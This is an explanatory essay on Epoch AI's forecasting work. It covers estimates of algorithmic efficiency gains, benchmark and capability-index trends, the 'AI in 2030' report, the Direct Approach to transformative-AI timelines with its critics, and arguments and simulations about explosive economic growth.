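Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next token in standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which errors shrink every year even if nothing else changes:

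L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The constants a and b measure how fast better methods reduce the error. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7x a year, which people often round to 3x.

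If training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year. With the slower 3x growth in training compute since Gemini Ultra, effective compute grows 9x a year.

Two outside estimates are close to Epoch's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a study of open models that found about 3x after allowing for cheaper hardware. But Ho and colleagues were cautious about extending their rate over many years. Doing so implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, and they found no gain that large in their data. They also warned that a new method may help large models far more than small ones.

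### A dispute over the size of the gains

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster rate for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach a given test score. That amount fell 16x a year by one way of averaging and 60x a year by another.

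This rate measures how quickly the compute needed to repeat an achievement falls, and repeating an achievement is easier than making it first. For example, a lab can train a small model on a larger one's answers, and the small model's compute figure excludes the compute used to train the larger one. The rate also includes gains from post-training, whereas Epoch's 2024 paper covered only pretraining. It is useful for judging how quickly a capability spreads, but less informative about how fast the best models improve.

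Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than 10x. When they added published estimates for other improvements, they could explain a reduction of less than 100x at small scale, far short of 22,000x.

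Much of the difference came from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. When the results are extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data make up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. On this view, much of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new ideas came from a few old ones that helped more as training runs got larger. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs they were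 meant to explain.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters less for the figures that AI companies quote. He guesses that companies compare models released fairly close together, so compute has not grown much between them. In his invented example, a company that triples its training compute measures a gain of about 3x, which would still be 2.5x if compute were held fixed.

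Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data may explain more of the gains than either methods or scale. Labs have replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the skills they want models to have. Millidge suspects that Meta's old Llama 2 still retains more information than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark measures.

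Anson Ho, joint first author of Epoch's 2024 paper, has become less sure of its result. In February 2026 he wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that published estimates, including error bars, ranged from about 1.1x to 300x a year. His paper had assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. He accepted a critic's argument that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. He also thought both data quality and scale had driven the measured gains. His best guess for all of training still rose, to about 10x a year, though this is a personal view that he suggested could easily change.

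| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5x (95% interval 1.4x to 8x) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x (95% interval 1.8x to 6.3x) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023 to 2025, with post-training | 16x to 60x |
| Gundlach | Same data and model size | 1.6x |
| Anson Ho's guess | All training, early 2026 | 10x (80% interval 2x to 50x) |

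The events of 2026 favor the higher estimates for training as a whole. Some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 1e26 FLOP, a fifth or less of what Grok 4 used in 2025. Larger training runs cannot explain those advances, so better data and post-training probably do. Epoch's estimate of 3x a year was reasonable for pretraining up to 2023 but is probably too low for AI training now.

### Predicting test scores

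In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Epoch's David Owen tested whether compute predicts benchmark scores. He fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points for single tasks. Single tasks were harder to predict because a model often goes from failing a task to solving it quite suddenly, and averaging smooths out these jumps.

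This test used past models whose compute was known. Someone forecasting future models would also have to predict how much compute labs will use and how well they will use it. A forecast based on compute alone could now be badly wrong, as the low-compute Claude models of 2026 show.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by leaving compute out. It also deals with the short life of most benchmarks, which stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they developed with funding from Google DeepMind. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assume that

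score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100% and α measures how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models that took several tests link easy benchmarks to hard ones, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

A single score for overall capability doesn't show how a model's abilities differ from task to task. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern.

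In late 2025, according to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch reported that progress on the index had sped up in early 2024, from about 8.2 points a year to 15.5. A copy of Epoch's trends page on Longterm Wiki gives a 90% interval of 13 to 18 for the faster rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) revises this account. It dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and gives a rate of 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The rate at least roughly doubled on either account, but the date and size of the increase depend on how Epoch divides the data.

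The faster trend has held up on new data, and the latest model is above it. Epoch originally scaled the index so that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. If scores rose 15.5 points a year from there, they would reach just under 170 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. Fable is therefore about three or four months ahead of the trend. Epoch noted that AI's growing role in AI research could speed up progress, but that Fable's score was only one data point.

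### "AI in 2030" after one year

Epoch's most detailed forecast of what AI will be able to do is *AI in 2030*, a report by David Owen that Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch published in September 2025. Owen extended the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy to 2030 and asked whether anything was likely to stop them. He then extended the trends in benchmark scores for four areas of science and engineering. The forecasts are conditional on scaling continuing, and Owen warned that the full effects of the capabilities he forecast might come after 2030.

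He expected frontier models in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and gigawatts of power. Spending is rising fast enough to reach that level. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If its spending keeps growing 4x a year, it will pass $100 billion a year during 2027. That total covers serving customers as well as training, so it does not mean that a single model will cost that much.

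In software, Owen expected AI by 2030 to fix bugs, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems without help. AI already does some work of this kind. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch experiment in which GLM 5.3, an openly available model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human input. Evidence from everyday work is less dramatic. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier.

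AI progressed much faster in mathematics than the report suggested. Owen expected AI to help mathematicians turn a sketch of a proof into a complete, formal one, and noted that leading mathematicians disagreed widely about when AI would produce results by itself. AI did so about a year later, in November 2026, when a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model took three days to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008 (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). OpenAI's AI also produced a computer-checked proof on the Yang–Mills equations, which underlie particle physics. The written version runs to 1,147 pages (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

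This miss shows a weakness in the method. Extending a benchmark trend can show when AI will pass an existing test, but most tests use questions with known answers. Owen could not have inferred from a perfect score whether AI could solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

In biology, he expected AI to predict well within a few years how small molecules attach to proteins, and to answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030. He thought predicting how any two proteins interact would take longer. The best-known result of 2026 was in a related task, designing new proteins. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 attached to their targets in lab tests. An 11% success rate is useful to researchers who can test hundreds of candidates,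 but it does not show that AI can reliably predict how any two proteins interact. The biology forecast looks on course, and progress has been far less surprising than in mathematics.

Owen's prediction about weather forecasting is the hardest of the four to judge because it was so modest that further gradual improvement would confirm it without testing it much. He wrote that AI methods already beat traditional ones for forecasts from hours to weeks ahead and would improve with more data. Europe's main forecasting center had begun using an AI model in its daily operations seven months before the report came out.

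### AI on Epoch's own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI also published a report by Kelly Hong on how six models handled real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI.

The tasks come from a single organization, and Epoch's standards may be unusually high. But most benchmarks use questions whose answers are easy to check, and labs train reasoning models by rewarding the same kind of answer, so a record score on the ECI does not mean a model can do a researcher's job.

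## What did Epoch AI's models say about transformative AI and economic growth?

Epoch AI has also tried to forecast when AI will transform the economy, which takes far more guesswork than forecasting chips or test scores. In most of this work, transformative AI means AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In January 2023, Epoch AI published a review of ten existing forecasts, five from explicit models and five from the judgment of individuals or groups. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it.

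Among the models, staff gave the most weight to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors". Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, then projected when developers could afford it. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" came second. Davidson did not model how AI works. He treated the years of research since the 1950s as failed attempts and estimated the chance that the next attempt would succeed. Among the judgment-based forecasts, staff most trusted those of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, and Metaculus, a forecasting website.

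| Forecast | Staff weight within its group | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 6% | 11% | after 2100 |
| All five models combined | | 8% | 27% | 2089 |
| Samotsvety | 40% | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 23% | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| All five judgments combined | | 25% | 57% | 2045 |

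The combined medians are 44 years apart, mainly because models like Davidson's leave a large chance that transformative AI is centuries away. Staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and their weights for biological anchors ranged from 14% to 83%. These weights don't show when staff themselves expected transformative AI. Epoch warned that the combined dates depended heavily on the weights and the method of averaging, and that the forecasts did not all define AI in the same way.

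### The Direct Approach

A month later, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed an alternative to biological anchors in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They objected that Cotra's estimate of the compute required spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that her model made no predictions that anyone could check along the way. Their method, which Epoch calls the Direct Approach, starts from how well language models predict text.

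A model's average prediction error, or loss, has two parts. One is the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove. The other is a gap caused by the model's own imperfections. Barnett and Besiroglu took a scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text. The other two terms make up the gap, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D increase.

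The size of the gap also determines how hard it is to tell the model's writing from a person's. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a human and the model would each be to write any given token. Every token shifts the judge's odds a little, and on average the logarithm of the odds moves by the size of the gap. So

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) / gap per token

Suppose the gap is 0.001 nats (natural-log units) per token and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the judge needs about 4,600 tokens, a little less than Epoch's figure of 5,600 for an average scientific paper.

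Human judges miss most of these tiny clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the number of tokens by a "slowdown factor". At Epoch's median guess of 53, a human expert would need about 244,000 tokens, or more than 40 papers, to identify the same model.

The last step assumes that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a scientist's, the model is at least as competent as the scientist. A competent model need not work like a human, since a program can play Go superbly without playing like one. The compute needed to imitate scientists is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to do science, and some other kind of training could require much less.

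With the Chinchilla constants, making the gap ten times smaller takes about 3 million times as much compute. A gap of 0.001 nats would take about 2e39 FLOP with 2022 methods, or about two trillion times the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra.

### From a bound to a date

Epoch AI used this bound in an interactive forecasting model, first released in May 2023. The two least certain inputs came from staff polls. The first was the length of text over which a model must pass as human, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The second was the slowdown factor, and the middle 70% of its distribution ran from about 10 to 290.

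Epoch then lowered the result because it was an upper bound. It moved every estimate two-sevenths of the way toward 1e25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 1e32 became 1e30. It also assigned less probability to values near 1e25, since training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI.

The forecast compares this requirement with the compute that developers could afford. Spending on the largest training run starts at about $61 million in 2023 and grows until it nears a cap, which is probably between 0.01% and 1.5% of world output. Chips improve in line with Epoch's 2022 study of graphics processors, with some gains from specialization added. Algorithms improve at a rate based on Epoch's computer vision study. Each simulation draws random values for these inputs, and transformative AI arrives in the first year that developers can afford the required compute.

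The latest published version gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch warned that these figures only showed what follows if past trends continue and were not the authors' "all-things-considered views".

The median was about 2036 with the original inputs. In October 2023, Epoch raised its assumed growth rates for spending and algorithms. The main text now puts spending growth at 146% to 246% a year, while the technical appendix still uses a range centered on 63%. Even 146% growth, or 2.46x a year, is slightly above the 2.4x a year that Epoch later measured for training costs. The median of 2029 may therefore depend on an assumed growth rate that was too high.

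### Criticisms of the Direct Approach

Small changes to the two polled inputs can move the forecast by decades. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tried three changes, none obviously unreasonable, on a version with a median of 2033. Assuming somewhat sharper human judges, 5 to 100 times slower than the ideal one, moved the median to 2039. Assuming judges only 2 to 5 times slower moved it to 2076. Requiring the model to pass as human across ten times as much text moved it to 2057.

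Barnett and Besiroglu had already argued that experiments could narrow the uncertainty. Volunteers could read text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, which would measure the slowdown factor directly. Epoch's published forecast still relied on the staff poll.

A deeper problem is that the Chinchilla law might not hold as far as the forecast extends it. The law comes from about 400 models trained on internet text, and the forecast applies it to scientific writing and to training runs many billions of times larger. Even in Epoch's refit, the estimate of E, the law's term for the unpredictability of human text, had a standard error of 0.03 nats. That term could therefore include a permanent model flaw ten times larger than the 0.001 gap in the example. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that the law might not hold and called their estimate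 highly speculative.

In 2024 Epoch itself reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published chart and found that the law's original formula fitted it poorly. In the corrected version, loss falls faster with scale, so shrinking the gap tenfold takes roughly 400,000 times as much compute instead of 3 million times. When Convergence Analysis put the new constants into a separate version of Epoch's code, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044 and the median compute requirement fell from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP. Most of the other criticisms would make the forecast later.

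Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tried different inputs for spending and algorithms, taken from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' forecasts, and to 2065 with those of the superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

The 2065 date deserves little weight because later evidence suggests the superforecasters' inputs were too low. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and costs to grow 6% to 11% a year after that, which would give at most $43 million in 2026. GPT-6 Astra probably cost more than $1 billion. They also expected algorithms to improve by no more than about 1.6x a year, well below Epoch's estimates for language models.

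But the superforecasters also doubted the Direct Approach. With their inputs, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance, using a definition that required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. Their poor forecasts of spending do not show that this doubt was wrong.

### Does better prediction mean a more capable model?

In November 2026, OpenAI released data relevant to the central idea of the Direct Approach. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI tested the models on code from its codebase that it had kept out of training.

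Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then barely changed for years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had about the same loss. Yet Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising faster in the middle of that period.

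*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which does not require a model to write like a person.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, and that one model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The acceleration is uncertain because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Nobody can put these numbers straight into the Direct Approach, because the unpredictability of OpenAI's code is unknown.

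The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows that loss alone is a poor guide to when a capability will arrive. It does not refute the Direct Approach as an upper bound, since an upper bound allows for the capability to arrive sooner. Refuting the bound would take a model that could not do the science but whose papers experts could not tell from a scientist's. Such a model could exist, because writing a convincing paper is easier than running the experiments it describes.

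The dated forecast, which gave a 57% chance by 2030, is easier to test. The result will be known in four years, though a single result can't show whether the percentage was right. To make the forecast, Epoch had to guess how far the true requirement lay below the bound, and the gains from reasoning training suggest that it was at least right to adjust downward.

### The case for explosive growth

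The Direct Approach estimates when transformative AI might arrive. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered whether economic growth could then reach about 30% a year, ten times the usual rate.

Their argument depends on which inputs an economy can produce more of. A standard formula for output is

Y = T × K^0.4 × W^0.6

where K is machines and buildings, W is workers and T is the level of technology (the exponents here are only illustrative). An economy can build machines much faster than its population grows. But doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 32%, so each further investment adds less.

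If AI could do everything that workers do, businesses could build AI workers as well as machines. Doubling both would double output, and businesses could invest the extra output in more of both. Some of the new workers would do research, which would raise T, so output would more than double. Growth would then speed up over time.

How fast this would go depends on what an AI worker costs. Suppose $30,000 of hardware could do a job that pays $60,000 a year. Ignoring electricity and other costs, the hardware would earn back its price in six months, and its owner could buy more. Few investments today pay off nearly that quickly.

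Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine arguments against explosive growth from AI, including regulation, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and slow adoption. The most serious is probably that production has bottlenecks. If AI does 90% of an industry's tasks, the 10% that people must still do limit the industry's output. Land, energy and raw materials could also become limits. Erdil and Besiroglu thought most of the objections would probably not be decisive, but that regulation and physical bottlenecks remained open questions. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and said high confidence was unwarranted.

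### GATE

In 2025, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch built this argument into a simulation called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). It has three linked parts. The first calculates how much effective compute results from investment in chips and better algorithms. The second uses an assumed relationship between effective compute and the share of the economy's tasks that AI can automate. The third calculates output, wages and investment. As AI automates more tasks, output rises, which pays for more compute and more automation.

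In GATE's standard scenario, economic growth reaches double digits well before AI can do every task. In the simulation, the gains from automation are so large that spending about $25 trillion on AI in 2025 would have been worthwhile. That is tens of times what companies actually spent.

A simple explanation for that number is that GATE leaves out many of investors' reasons for caution, though it could also mean that they were missing an enormous opportunity. In the model, investors know how much compute automation will take, but real investors have to guess. Factories and power stations also take years to build, however much money is available. Optional settings add some of these constraints, but an assumed link between compute and automated tasks still determines most of the results. Epoch presented GATE as a tool for exploring scenarios and advised against taking its exact numbers literally.

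By 2026 the AI industry was investing about $1 trillion a year, a small fraction of what GATE had suggested for 2025, and the world economy was still growing at around 3% a year. These figures don't refute the case for explosive growth, which depends on AI that can replace workers across most of the economy. All six models failed Kelly Hong's November test, which is good evidence that AI can't do this yet. If AI passed tests like that in most occupations and growth stayed near 3% for years, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

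### What Epoch's own researchers expected

Epoch's researchers have disagreed in public about how soon transformative AI will arrive. In early 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett debated on Epoch's podcast whether it was three years or three decades away. Erdil expected the longer wait and put his median for the full automation of remote work at around 2045, far later than the Direct Approach's median for transformative AI.

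In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that AI still lacked several basic abilities, such as carrying out long projects reliably, and that each past advance of that size had required a large increase in compute. He expected compute growth to slow around 2030 as it became too expensive to sustain. He also doubted that AI researchers could speed up progress enormously by themselves, because they would still need compute for experiments.

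Events in 2026 are partly evidence against his view. Capabilities rose quickly even though the largest training runs grew more slowly than Epoch projected. AI agents now complete much longer tasks than they did when he wrote, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians could not prove. His argument about compute still looks sound, and his date for full automation could still be right.

In April 2025, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Its stated aim is to automate all work. Critics objected to the aim itself and to the founders' ties to Epoch, because Epoch had received money from donors worried about the dangers of AI and some of its best-known researchers were now trying to speed up AI development. Others asked whether the founders' enthusiasm for automation had influenced their research at Epoch.

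Besiroglu answered that automating labor would create enormous abundance and raise living standards. He argued that people could live well even if wages fell, because they would also have income from investments, rents and government support. His reply addresses the first criticism better than the second. The explosive-growth paper came out well before Mechanize existed, and it includes a long list of reasons why its thesis might be wrong. GATE came out only weeks before Mechanize launched, so readers have more reason to check its assumptions, which they can do in the interactive version Epoch published.
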